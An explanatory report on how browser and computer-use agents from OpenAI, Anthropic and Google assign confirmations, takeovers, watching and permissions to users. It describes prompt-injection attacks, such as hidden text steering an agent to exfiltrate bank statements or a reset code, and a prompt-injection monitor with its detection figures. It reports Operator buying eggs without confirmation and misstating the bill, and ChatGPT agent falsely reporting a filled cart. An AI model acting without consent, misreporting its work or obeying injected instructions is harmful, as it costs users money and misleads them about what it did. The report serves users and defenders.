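# How computer-use and browser agents assign intervention duties to their users

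## What a browser or computer-use agent asks of its user

A browser agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on web pages by clicking, typing and navigating. A computer-use agent operates a computer's whole screen, including programs other than the browser. Since late 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Perplexity and Meta have released such agents to order groceries, book tables and fill in forms. The companies leave some of the work to the user, such as approving a payment, typing a password or watching the screen. Each of these is an intervention duty, something the vendor expects the user to do to keep the task safe or finish it.

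### How the agent works

*Introducing Operator* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of its first browser agent, describes the basic mechanism. Suppose a user asks for a restaurant table for four on Friday. Software takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to an AI model with the request. The model returns an action, such as clicking the date field, and the software performs it. The software then takes a screenshot of the updated page, which the model uses to choose the next action. This cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is done, gets stuck, or reaches a step that needs the user. Some agents also read a page's text directly, but they follow the same cycle.

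The method needs no special connection to the website, so an agent can in principle use any site a person can, and it can do most of the damage a person could do there.

The damage an agent can do depends partly on where its browser runs. Google's auto browse uses a local browser, the user's own copy of Chrome, and can reach every site the user can, including those where the user is already signed in, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. OpenAI now offers a cloud browser, which runs on the company's computers. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it starts without the user's existing logins and keeps working after the user closes the laptop. This allows unattended operation, in which the agent works while the user is not watching and may not be reachable.

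### Why the user has work to do

Google warns that auto browse may click the wrong button, put the wrong quantity in a cart, buy something without permission, or report a task as done when it is not. Agents can correct many such errors by checking the screen again after they act. For example, an agent that lands on the wrong page can detect this in the next screenshot and go back.

Reviewing an action afterward doesn't help if the agent has already sent an email or paid for a non-refundable room. According to OpenAI, a person using its cloud browser is supposed to review an action beforehand if it is hard to reverse or creates a financial, legal, account or other real-world commitment.

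Users also face prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page, email or file to try to make the agent act against its user's wishes. The attack can work because the model receives both the user's request and the page's contents as material to interpret, and may mistake one for the other. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, a help page for the company's browser extension, gives the example of a to-do list with invisible text telling the agent to fetch the user's bank statements and paste them into the document. In an example from OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a user asks the agent to check their calendar and recent emails and find a restaurant for a group dinner. While researching, the agent comes across a malicious comment with instructions to find a password reset code in Gmail and send it to another website. The comment could do little if the agent had no access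 to the mailbox, so the user's earlier choice of what to connect matters a good deal.

Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded less than 0.08% of the time in its internal tests, which combined known effective techniques, but warns that those tests may not cover new attacks. Attackers can also keep trying new wordings, so the figure doesn't reliably predict a user's risk on the open web. Users will have trouble spotting the attack itself, because its text may be invisible on the screen. They can still notice when the agent turns to an unrelated topic, opens an unexpected site or requests sensitive information, and Anthropic advises them to stop the task at once if it does.

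### The six duties

| Duty | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting permissions beforehand | Decides which sites, accounts and kinds of action the agent may use | Blocking the agent from a bank's website |
| Confirming an action | Allows or refuses an action that the agent has described | Approving a booking after reading the date and price |
| Taking over a step | Operates the agent's browser directly, then hands control back | Typing a password and a security code |
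| Watching | Follows the agent's steps as they happen | Keeping the tab in view while the agent works in an email account |
| Stopping the agent | Interrupts or ends the task | Pressing Stop when the agent opens an unrelated site |
| Checking the result | Compares the outcome with the request | Opening the cart to count the items |

Permissions affect how much of the other work the user still has to do. A user may choose a permission mode, which sets how often the agent asks before acting, or give a standing permission, which covers later actions on a site or through an account. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes both. The "Always allow actions on this site" option lets the agent take many actions there without asking, though a few, such as downloading a file, still need approval.

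Two people who never open the settings may supervise their agents quite differently, because the defaults differ between products. By default, OpenAI's cloud browser asks the user before it opens a new website. The newer version of Anthropic's side panel defaults to "Automatically approve", under which an automated action review checks each step in place of the user.

### Pauses and advice

A product enforces a duty when it pauses until the user acts. Confirmation and takeover usually work this way. OpenAI's cloud browser pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or approval. 9to5Google (2026) reported that when Google launched auto browse, users had to press the final "buy" button themselves.

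Other duties exist mainly as advice on a help page. Google calls monitoring "the most important way to protect against risk" in auto browse, but it doesn't describe the agent generally pausing when the user looks away. It provides a Stop button, but the user has to notice the problem first. OpenAI tells cloud browser users to check the result and its sources before relying on them.

OpenAI's watch mode was an exception because it required users to supervise Operator closely on particularly sensitive sites, such as email and financial services.

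Even an enforced duty is not fully reliable, because something has to trigger the pause. OpenAI wrote that Operator "should ask for approval" before a significant action, and Google writes that Gemini "aims to ask". *The new era of browsing*, Google's announcement of auto browse, likewise says the feature "is designed to" pause for confirmation. These are statements of intent. If the model fails to recognise a click as a purchase, it may not ask the user, and Google lists an unauthorised purchase among the possible errors. A pause also does not guarantee attention, since the user may approve a request without reading it, just to clear it from the screen.

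Vendors can avoid some approval requests by prohibiting an action, so that the agent will not perform it even with the user's permission. Anthropic's permissions guide lists purchases and account creation as prohibited for Claude in Chrome. The user then has nothing to approve but has to do that part of the task personally.

The advice matters more because Google holds the user responsible for what auto browse does during a task, including unexpected purchases. If a user ignores a recommendation to watch, the agent keeps working, and the user still has to deal with the consequences. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined in three user studies whether people who do watch and check catch the errors.

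### Five roles for the user

The duties describe individual pieces of work. For the user's position as a whole, the most useful vocabulary comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to work without the user, and they distinguish five levels by the role that remains:

- An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for particular pieces of it.
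- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take control at any point.
- A consultant supplies preferences, expertise and feedback while the agent leads. There may be no way to take over directly.
- An approver steps in only when the agent is blocked, needs credentials or wants consent for a consequential action.
- An observer can read the activity logs and use an emergency off switch, but cannot otherwise steer.

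Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. They describe how one imaginary agent would behave at each level of autonomy, with the same model, tools and request for a report on the economics of generative AI. A user acting as collaborator edits the agent's plan and does the data analysis. A user acting as approver sees the plan but can't change it, and the agent contacts them when it needs a login or confirmation of the report's format. Even a very capable agent can therefore ask the user before every step, if its maker designs it that way.

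OpenAI's Operator, despite its name, counts as a collaborator's agent in this scheme, which is reasonable because its users could take control of the browser whenever they liked. But someone who started a grocery order, did something else and came back to approve the payment was acting as an approver. The roles describe what a design allows and expects, but users may be more passive in practice. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the scheme to thirty agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that many span several levels.

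Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a disengaged user in the approver role may approve requests without considering them. They also doubt that an agent can always tell which actions are consequential enough to raise with the user. Both problems affect confirmations, which are useful only if the agent asks at the right moment and the user thinks before answering.

One proposal is to measure an agent's autonomy by running it on a set of tasks with no help, then adding approvals, advice and closer collaboration until it reaches a chosen success rate. The least help it needs to reach that rate determines its autonomy level. This would show how much help an agent needs to finish its tasks, but it may need more supervision to finish them safely. An agent that completes every purchase without help but occasionally buys the wrong item could still be rated highly autonomous if the chosen success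 rate allows for those errors.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) places the five roles in the same tradition as the SAE J3016 levels of driving automation. At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over when the system requests it. The comparison is weak for two reasons. A browser agent, unlike a car, can usually pause for as long as the user needs. A malicious instruction on a web page may also be invisible to the user, whereas a driver can see most hazards through the windscreen.

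### The products, October 2024 to December 2026

- **October 2024:** Anthropic gave developers a test version of computer use, which let its Claude models operate a desktop.
- **December 2024:** Google introduced Project Mariner, a browser prototype for trusted testers, on the 11th, according to the AI Agent Index's *Mariner*. The company has since closed it, as Android Authority reported in *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026).
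- **January 2025:** OpenAI released Operator to Pro subscribers in the United States on the 23rd.
- **July 2025:** Perplexity released Comet, a browser with a built-in agent. On the 17th OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which absorbed Operator, as the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025) record. OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent as well.
- **August 2025:** Anthropic began testing Claude in Chrome.
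- **October 2025:** OpenAI launched the Atlas browser on the 21st, as Oreskovic reported in *OpenAI unveils its Atlas web browser in a bid to supplant Google* (2025). It has since retired the browser, a step confirmed in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*.
- **January 2026:** Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, an agent for work on a user's files and applications. Google launched auto browse on the 28th, and by August its help page also covered Gemini Spark, an agent that can use a local or a remote browser.
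- **July 2026:** OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks, on the 9th. Its cloud browser gained the ability to work on signed-in websites on 25 August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).
- **September 2026:** OpenAI began releasing dots, always-on agents with their own cloud computers, on the 29th.

By December 2026, then, Mariner, Operator, ChatGPT agent and Atlas had all gone.

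### What the documents can establish

Help pages and announcements show what a vendor promised and what it asked of users at a particular time, but someone has to run the agent to find out how often it actually pauses before a payment.

These documents, and the duties they give users, can also change within months while the product keeps its name. In July 2026 OpenAI told cloud browser users to use only public websites that didn't require sign-in or payment. By November the same help page explained how to sign in and approve a payment. Under Google's April 2026 instructions for auto browse, the agent began once the user submitted a request. The August version added a plan for the user to review first.

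Some documents contradict themselves or each other. In September 2026, OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent opened with a notice that the product was no longer available, but also listed the plans on which it was "currently available". In *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one subscriber wrote that the feature had been missing from every device for more than a month, and another complained that the command in the help text did not work. In November 2026, Anthropic's two pages on Claude in Chrome gave conflicting rules about sensitive data. The permissions guide allowed the agent to enter potentially sensitive information with explicit permission, but the safety page listed "inputting sensitive data" among the things Claude may not do, so a user who read both could not tell which rule the software followed.

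## OpenAI's 2025 agents: Operator, ChatGPT agent and Atlas

OpenAI has withdrawn all three agents in favour of newer products, including the cloud browser. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gives 9 August 2026 as the Atlas browser's last day. The agents' design still matters because it established the terms "takeover mode", "user confirmations" and "watch mode", which OpenAI was already using when it launched Operator in January 2025.

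### Operator's four mechanisms

Before launching Operator, OpenAI sorted the tasks users might request, and the steps needed to complete them, by how much harm they could cause and how easily someone could undo it. The *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety document for the product, gives the example of buying shoes. The agent can search for shoes freely, but completing the purchase needs a safeguard because the user may end up with the wrong pair. OpenAI considered buying or selling shares too risky to allow.

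OpenAI trained Operator to ask the user to take over the browser when a page required a login, payment details or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that sites use to keep out bots. The user typed directly into the browser while Operator took no screenshots, so the model never received the password. Operator then continued on the signed-in page, where it could do most of what the user could do, so the takeover protected the password but not the account. Operator also handed control back when it got stuck.

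Operator prepared actions with effects outside the browser, such as submitting an order or sending an email, then asked the user to confirm before it made the last click. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks it to delete all the emails under a Gmail label. Operator selects them and asks the user whether to go ahead with the deletion. If the user is away, the emails should stay in place until someone answers.

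Some tasks never got that far. OpenAI trained Operator to refuse banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, such as a decision on a job application.

On email, financial and other sensitive sites, watch mode paused the task if the user became inactive or left the page. A notice showed the site's name and two buttons, "Keep paused" and "Monitor task". The task could resume once the user came back.

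The first three mechanisms depended on the model recognising what kind of step it had reached, while watch mode depended on the site. If a user looked away on an ordinary shopping site, Operator would keep working, and only the model's judgement could stop it before the order went through. If the user looked away on Gmail, the task stopped. OpenAI later gave developers a "sensitive domain" check, similar to watch mode, for their own agents.

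Even so, watch mode could only detect that someone was there. OpenAI doesn't define "inactive", but a user who kept the page open and moved the mouse now and then while reading something else would probably have counted as active.

### How often Operator erred, and how often it asked

To find out how many mistakes users would face without these safeguards, OpenAI ran the unprotected model on 100 prompts that resembled likely uses, such as purchases and email management. It made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were at least partly irreversible or possibly severe:

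- It sent an email to the wrong recipient.
- It wrongly removed email labels in bulk, on two occasions.
- It set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item for a food delivery.

Five serious errors in a sample of 100 are too few to give a precise rate. The true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%.

OpenAI reports that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by approximately 90%, but it doesn't explain how it calculated this figure. In a separate test of 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it, on average (its recall). The two figures are close, as one would expect if the 90% assumed that users catch every mistake Operator shows them. Real users might miss some. To catch the mistake in the medication reminder, for example, a user would have to notice the date before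 approving it.

At 92% recall, an agent still fails to ask the expected question for about one risky action in twelve. Recall also ignores unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. OpenAI did not publish how often Operator interrupted people needlessly. OpenAI also reported 94% recall for refusals on a set of synthetic high-risk tasks.

### The monitor

Prompt injection required additional safeguards, because an agent that has accepted a malicious instruction may not ask the user about it. OpenAI tested the model on 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions. The model was susceptible in 62% of them with no protection, 47% with written instructions to be careful, and 23% in its final form. OpenAI's staff reviewed the remaining failures by hand and judged only one truly concerning.

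A second model, the prompt injection monitor, caught that attack. It examined the screen while Operator worked. If it detected a possible attack, it paused the task and the user had to decide whether to continue.

The monitor detected 99% of the 77 attacks that testers had devised, missing one borderline case that Operator itself resisted. In that test, 90% of its alarms were correct. During normal operation, it flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300.

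That false alarm rate is low, but attacks are presumably rare too. If one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, the monitor would raise about 34 false alarms for each real one. A user who had dismissed a few dozen false alarms might well dismiss a real one. The score also depended on which attacks OpenAI knew about. After testers discovered new ones in a single session, the company raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day. The quick fix is encouraging, but until then the monitor had been missing about a fifth of the attacks in the test.

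### The dozen eggs

Two weeks after its launch, Operator spent $31.43 of technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler's money without asking him. Fowler described this in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* dates it to 7 February 2025.

Fowler gave Operator his address and asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could get delivered. It needed access to grocery delivery services, so he logged in, without thinking about the credit cards saved in those accounts. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

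The eggs cost $13.19, more than twice the Mercato price. Operator also paid a $3 tip, a $3 priority fee, $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees and 25 cents for a bag. It reported the purchase in its window afterwards, but gave the total as $19.68.

OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests this was not the only case. It promised stricter confirmation requirements for transactions and better detection of ambiguous situations in which the model should ask by default. Fowler's remark about adding eggs may have created such a situation, though The Washington Post column doesn't establish why the model went ahead.

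The takeover for the login had worked as intended. But because the card was already on file, Operator didn't need payment details and had no reason to hand the checkout back to Fowler. Watch mode evidently didn't cover Instacart, since the agent continued after he left. The only remaining safeguard was a confirmation before the purchase, which depended on the model recognising that it was about to buy something. That safeguard failed, and Fowler learned of the purchase from his credit card app. Operator's own account of the bill was almost $12 too low.

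One purchase doesn't show how often this happened. In AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?*, another tester had Operator prepare orders for a laptop, flights and groceries, and it bought none of them. This is weak reassurance because the tester had withheld permission and had not supplied the login and payment information for the laptop and flights. Fowler's saved card had removed that second barrier.

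### The o3 version

On 23 May 2025 OpenAI replaced Operator's original model, based on GPT-4o, with one based on its newer o3 model. OpenAI trained the new version further on when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. When OpenAI (2025) repeated the confirmation test, recall rose from 92% to 94%. The result most relevant to the eggs is that the new model asked before every financial transaction in the test set, but OpenAI didn't say how many transactions the set contained or how the old model had done on them.

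The change also reduced needless refusals, from 30% to 13% on OpenAI's test. Susceptibility to prompt injection fell only from 23% to 20%, and the monitor stayed the same. With the new version, most users would therefore have had fewer tasks to do by hand, but much the same need to approve actions and watch the agent.

### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent, which followed in July 2025, combined Operator's browser with deep research, OpenAI's tool for writing long research reports. It could also run code and read data from connected apps such as Gmail, but to act on those sites it needed the user to log in through the browser. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes the same four mechanisms that Operator had: permission before consequential actions, takeover for logins, active supervision of tasks such as sending email, and refusal of bank transfers.

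OpenAI extended watch mode in ChatGPT agent so that it stayed on for the rest of a run once the agent had used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a signed-in email or bank account (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). A user who asked the agent to check one email and then spend half an hour comparing hotels might therefore have had to keep watching during the hotel search too.

Scheduling, however, made it easier to leave the agent unattended. After a task finished, the user could set it to repeat daily, weekly or monthly, and OpenAI suggested a metrics report every Monday morning as an example. On its help page, OpenAI told users to keep monitoring the agent but didn't explain what a scheduled run would do if it needed a login or an approval while the user was away. It might have waited. The AI Agent Index records that the agent could sometimes proceed when a user didn't provide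 the feedback it had requested, but doesn't specify when.

By then, a takeover could also affect later tasks. The user opened a menu, chose "Take over browser", typed the password and returned control. The agent then tried to resume, though it sometimes had to ask again. The browser kept its cookies, the small files that keep a person signed in, so one takeover could give later tasks continuing access to the same account. OpenAI advised users to clear the browser's data after sensitive sessions.

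OpenAI also warned users against vague, open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything." If an email contains a malicious instruction, carrying it out could look like part of that task. With a narrower request, such as listing unanswered emails from one client, both the model and the user can more easily detect a step that doesn't belong. The advice is sensible, but it requires users to do some of the safety work when they write the prompt, before the agent has done anything they could inspect.

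OpenAI compared the new agent with both versions of Operator. The last three rows below show results for the visual browser. Those tests ran the model without the monitors that normally assist it.

| Test | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Asked for confirmation when needed | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 92% | 98% | 89% |
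| Ignored irrelevant instructions on a page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Resisted attempts to steal data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Resisted attempts to make it fetch and send out data | 58% | 75% | 67% |

The confirmation rates for Operator are slightly lower than those OpenAI had published before, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. It cautions that the test underestimates how often ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation, because many of the recorded failures were not real failures. Confirmation rates were much higher for the most critical actions, at 100% for financial transactions and for changes to who can access a document, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

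ChatGPT agent was better than the o3 version of Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions, but worse at refusing account transfers and resisting data theft. It also had access to more of the user's data. OpenAI acknowledged that its overall risk was higher than Operator's. A user who connected an inbox to ChatGPT agent had more reason to watch it than an Operator user did, even though it could work for longer without help.

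### Atlas

Atlas, released in October 2025, put the agent in a local browser with the user's existing logins. Operator had started from a separate browser, where the user had to take over to log in to each account. Atlas could remove that step, and the user had to decide on the agent's access before the task began.

The main choice was between logged-in and logged-out mode. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* explains that in logged-out mode the agent ignored existing cookies and could enter an account only with the user's specific approval. This mode suits tasks such as comparing tent prices. A task that needs the user's order history requires a login, which also lets the agent do anything else the account allows.

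Atlas kept the substance of watch mode. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) says the agent pauses on certain sensitive sites, such as financial institutions, to make sure the user is watching. The announcement doesn't mention email, which OpenAI had named for both Operator and ChatGPT agent, so a user couldn't tell from it whether the agent would still stop if left alone in an inbox.

The wording on confirmations was also looser. OpenAI had said that Operator should ask before "any significant action". Its release notes for the *ChatGPT Atlas* browser describe the agent as "trained to ask before taking many important actions", which implies that it might take others without asking. Users could add their own approval checkpoints in a box for custom instructions. These were further instructions to the model, so they presumably had the same weakness as the built-in confirmations.

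Other limits applied whether or not anyone was paying attention. The agent couldn't download files, install extensions, run code in the browser or open other programs on the computer. It also couldn't use saved passwords or autofill data, so it had no access to a card stored in the browser. It could still reach a card stored with a shop if the user was signed in there, as Fowler had been.

Pages the agent visited didn't appear in the browsing history, which made its work harder to check afterwards. Early on, tasks tended to stop after a few minutes, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026). In February 2026 OpenAI made the agent more persistent at tedious work, such as going through hundreds of emails for action items. OpenAI still advised users to monitor what the agent did, which by then could mean watching a much longer task.

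### When supervision takes longer than the task

Reviewers had complained about this from the start. Bloomberg's Rachel Metz got Operator to order ice cream with some guidance and approval, but Futurism quotes her as writing, "I had to monitor it the entire time." She warned that people who couldn't trust such agents might decide to do the job themselves. TweakTown's *AI Agents like OpenAI's 'Operator' have a long way to go* complained that Operator asked so many follow-up questions that "it negated any time saved". The blogger Simon Willison noted that it asked for confirmation frequently even in OpenAI's launch demonstration.

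Fowler received eggs because Operator asked too little, but he also listed its constant pauses for information among its biggest limitations. Futurism quoted a Reddit user who was annoyed that Operator didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to. Fewer interruptions would not have satisfied either user if Operator had cut the wrong ones.

OpenAI responded that speed mattered less if the agent worked in the background. Before the launch of ChatGPT agent, its product lead, Yash Kumar, told The Verge that users weren't meant to sit and watch it. He also said that on certain sites, users would have to stay on the tab because of watch mode. The two statements are compatible only if most tasks don't involve those sites.

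Many users left ChatGPT agent to work unattended. MacStories' *Some Early Tests and Notes on ChatGPT Agent* describes the agent working through 33 issues of a newsletter for an hour without interruption. A reviewer for Android Authority left for coffee while the agent read car listings, and it was still working about ten minutes later. These jobs involved a lot of reading and nothing to approve, so the agent could save the user effort even though it was slow.

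A person can often place an online order in a few minutes, and an agent's user may still have to supply the login and card details and approve the purchase. The Verge found that a human could do many everyday consumer tasks much faster than ChatGPT agent. Its reporter waited 50 minutes for the agent to choose five lamps on Etsy and add them to a cart. The agent reported that it had added them, but the cart in the reporter's own browser was empty, so checking the result took extra work.

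These are the impressions of individual testers, who didn't time the same tasks with and without the agent, but they suggest that OpenAI's safeguards required the most effort from users on the short transactions it often advertised. The company seems to have recognized the problem, since it said when it launched ChatGPT agent that it would keep adjusting how much oversight it required from the user, to make the product more useful while keeping it safe.

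## OpenAI's 2026 agents: the cloud browser, Dots and ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI designed its 2026 agents to keep working while the user is away. ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks, uses the cloud browser when a task needs a website. A user can ask it from a phone to reconcile invoices in their company's accounting software, then turn the phone off. Because nobody is watching, the user has to do most of the supervising before the task starts or when the agent stops to ask.

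### Which websites the agent may open

OpenAI gives cloud browser users three settings for website access:

- **Always ask**, the default, lets the user review every request to open a new website.
- **Auto approve** has ChatGPT review the address and ask the user only if it seems unsafe.
- **Always allow** opens every website without asking. OpenAI recommends against it.

Users can also allow or block individual sites, and those choices override the general setting, so someone who picks "Auto approve" can still block their bank's site.

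"Auto approve" is a narrow kind of automated action review. Checking a site's address can keep the agent off a fake airline site, but it does little about a malicious comment on a genuine restaurant site. A person reviewing the same address under "Always ask" would probably approve it too. Site approval is more useful against the next step of an attack. If the comment tells the agent to send the user's emails to an unfamiliar website, the agent has to ask before opening that site, and the user can question why a restaurant search needs it.

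The cost is more interruptions. Comparing flights on six new sites could mean six requests, which makes the looser settings tempting.

ChatGPT also decides whether to use the cloud browser or a connected app, such as Gmail. The two have separate permissions, so if a user blocks Gmail's website but leaves the Gmail app connected, ChatGPT can presumably still access the mailbox through the app.

### Signing in

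When a task needs an account, ChatGPT pauses and presents a secure sign-in form. Before the form appears, a second model checks the request and the destination of the user's details for signs of phishing. The user can check the website's address and a preview of the form, or inspect the live page. The username and password then go straight to the cloud browser. The agent's model doesn't receive them, and OpenAI doesn't store them.

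The phishing check matters because the agent, not the user, found the page. If the agent followed a bad link, it could present the user with a convincing copy of their bank's login page. With the check, a fake page has to get past both the review model and the user. But a user who knows that a model has already checked the page may look at it less carefully.

As with ChatGPT agent, the user stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires or they clear that site's data in the settings.

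The session also carries over between devices. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer signed in to two sites on an iPhone and could then use both from a Mac.

### Confirmation and takeover

Even if the user chooses "Always allow" for a website, ChatGPT is supposed to ask in the chat before it confirms a booking or makes a payment. In one of OpenAI's examples, the agent finds an appointment slot at the DMV, the American driver-licensing office, and prepares the booking, then waits for the user's approval.

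This confirmation still depends on the model recognising what it is about to do, which Operator failed to do when it bought Fowler's eggs. It is also unclear whether the agent would ask before making ordinary edits, such as updating records in accounting software, which OpenAI suggests as a use for the cloud browser. A wrong figure in a ledger is easy to correct once noticed, so the agent might reasonably not ask, and the user would have to find the mistake when checking the result.

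If the agent gets stuck, it asks the user to take over the cloud browser on a phone or computer. The user can also ask for a link and take control at any time. OpenAI promises that the model can't see a password entered in the sign-in form. It doesn't repeat that promise for takeover on its help page, so the form is the safer place to enter a password.

Some users couldn't take over when the agent asked them to. A MacStories reviewer tried signed-in browsing the day after OpenAI introduced it and couldn't get it to work at all in Safari on a Mac. Some websites blocked the login. On others, the agent asked the reviewer to take over, but the interface froze or the login panel never appeared. On an iPhone, a simple login worked at once, and the reviewer was able to take over on Apple's affiliate dashboard and get past a CAPTCHA after several challenges.

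Watch mode doesn't appear on the cloud browser's help page. OpenAI tells users to follow progress in the conversation but doesn't describe any pause if they leave, even when the agent is in an email account, where Operator would have stopped.

### From July to November

The first version of the cloud browser left far more of the work to users. It was limited to public pages, and OpenAI didn't let it accept credentials or use autofill or password managers.

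| Situation | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A site requires a login | The task stops | The agent pauses for the sign-in form |
| A site requires payment | The task stops | The agent asks for confirmation, if it supports the transaction |
| A CAPTCHA appears | The task may stop, and the user may get the page back | The agent may ask the user to take over |
| The browser has saved cookies | They can't sign the agent in | They keep the agent signed in until the session expires |
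| The user leaves | The task continues | The task continues |

The last row is the same in both versions, but an unattended agent can do more in the later one. In July it could fill in a public form asking a plumber for a quote, and might send the wrong details. By November it could be working in the user's accounts.

OpenAI's advice on approvals became shorter over the same period. On the July page, OpenAI told users to check the website and recipient, the item or date, any change to a price or account, and the action itself before confirming. On the November page, it tells them to check "website addresses, sign-in previews, screenshots, and confirmation requests". The July list would be more useful to someone approving a payment, although OpenAI wrote it when the agent couldn't make payments.

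On the July page, OpenAI also warned of two faults that could mislead an attentive user. On an iPhone, a task might appear paused after the user had approved an action, and the final screenshot could be blank even though the task was complete. OpenAI advised checking the linked source or result before retrying after a blank screenshot. A user who retried without checking might send the plumber the same request twice.

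### Permissions for connected apps

OpenAI recommends a connected app over the browser when the app can do the job. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels of permission, though not every account or app offers all of them:

| Level | What ChatGPT does without asking |
|---|---|
| Always ask | Nothing: it asks before reading or changing anything |
| Allow read actions | Reads information |
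| Allow low-risk actions | Also makes changes it considers low-risk |
| Allow all actions | Performs every supported action |

The standard setting for a whole account doesn't include "Allow all actions", but a user may be able to choose it for one app or one connected account. Someone could then let ChatGPT take any action in a calendar and still require approval for everything in a mailbox. Two accounts with the same app, such as a work inbox and a private one, can also have different settings.

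"Allow low-risk actions" is the hardest level to predict because OpenAI doesn't give examples of low-risk changes. It does list actions that may need more review, including sending a message, buying something, changing who has access to a document, and creating or editing a file. Since even editing a file can count as risky, users can't easily tell which changes ChatGPT will make without asking. For higher-risk requests, ChatGPT may ask for confirmation or refuse.

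When ChatGPT does need approval, it shows a card that names the app and describes the action. The user can refuse or allow the action once. Depending on the account and the action, the card may also offer "Allow low-risk actions" or "Always allow". Either option approves the current action and grants a standing permission for later ones, so a user who wants to approve a single calendar entry can loosen the rules for the whole account. The card appears mid-task, when the user mostly wants the task to continue. That is a poor time to make a lasting decision, so "Allow once" is the better choice for anyone in doubt.

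Lowering a permission later doesn't disconnect the app. To end access completely, the user has to disconnect the account.

### When an employer sets the rules

Members of managed workspaces, such as those run by companies and universities, don't get "Always allow" on the approval card, so an employee can't use the card to stop being asked to approve the same kind of email. OpenAI also withholds the option for connections that are available automatically and for actions that need additional safety review.

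OpenAI lets administrators choose an approval setting for the whole workspace and a different one for a particular app, so one person can decide how many approval requests hundreds of colleagues will see.

Workspace agents, which a company's staff can build and share, divide intervention duties further. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), they need human approval by default for any action that can change data, but the builder can change this requirement. In Slack, the agent can't pause for each user to sign in, so it generally works through a shared connection or one that the builder set up. A colleague who makes a request in a Slack channel may therefore trigger an action in an account they don't own, under approval rules they didn't choose and may not know about.

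OpenAI tells administrators to decide how people will review, approve and undo such actions before rolling these agents out widely. That seems right, because if the person asking can't see the rules, only the builder or the administrator can sensibly be responsible for them.

### Elevated Risk

OpenAI marks some features with an "Elevated Risk" label, an exclamation mark inside a shield. *Elevated Risk labels* explains that these features create risks, most often prompt injection, that industry safeguards don't yet fully address. The label usually comes with guidance on what the feature changes, and OpenAI may remove it once it considers the risk reasonably controlled.

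The label also has a legal meaning that users might not guess from the icon. OpenAI offers these features as optional early access and excludes them from its standard representations and warranties, so turning one on weakens the user's contractual position as well as exposing their data.

OpenAI asks users to enable such a feature only if they understand the risk and are comfortable with it. Most people can't estimate how likely a prompt injection is, and the label doesn't give a figure, but they can judge how much they would lose. They risk more by giving an agent network access on a machine full of client records than by giving the same access to an agent working on a hobby website.

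### The Chrome extension

OpenAI also has an extension that works in the user's own copy of Chrome. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes it as of June 2026, under the name of the company's coding assistant, Codex. The extension has since become one of the ways ChatGPT can use a computer. If the user is already signed in to Gmail or Salesforce, the agent is too, so there is no sign-in form to make the user stop and think.

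By default, the agent asks before it uses each new website, and the user can allow the site for the current chat, always allow it, or decline. The settings keep a list of allowed sites and a list of blocked ones. If the user removes a site from the allowed list, the agent asks again before using it. An option called "always allow browser content", which carries the Elevated Risk label, turns off all website prompts.

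Browsing history is the exception, because the agent has to ask each time before using it. The approval covers only that request, and OpenAI provides no option to always allow access. History can contain search terms, addresses of a company's internal pages, and activity from the user's other signed-in devices. A malicious page might get the agent to copy some of this elsewhere.

This is stricter than OpenAI's treatment of connected apps, where a user can let ChatGPT read everything without asking. The history rule accounts for the harm that reading can do even when the agent changes nothing. The same reasoning would apply to a connected mailbox, which may well contain more secrets than a browsing history.

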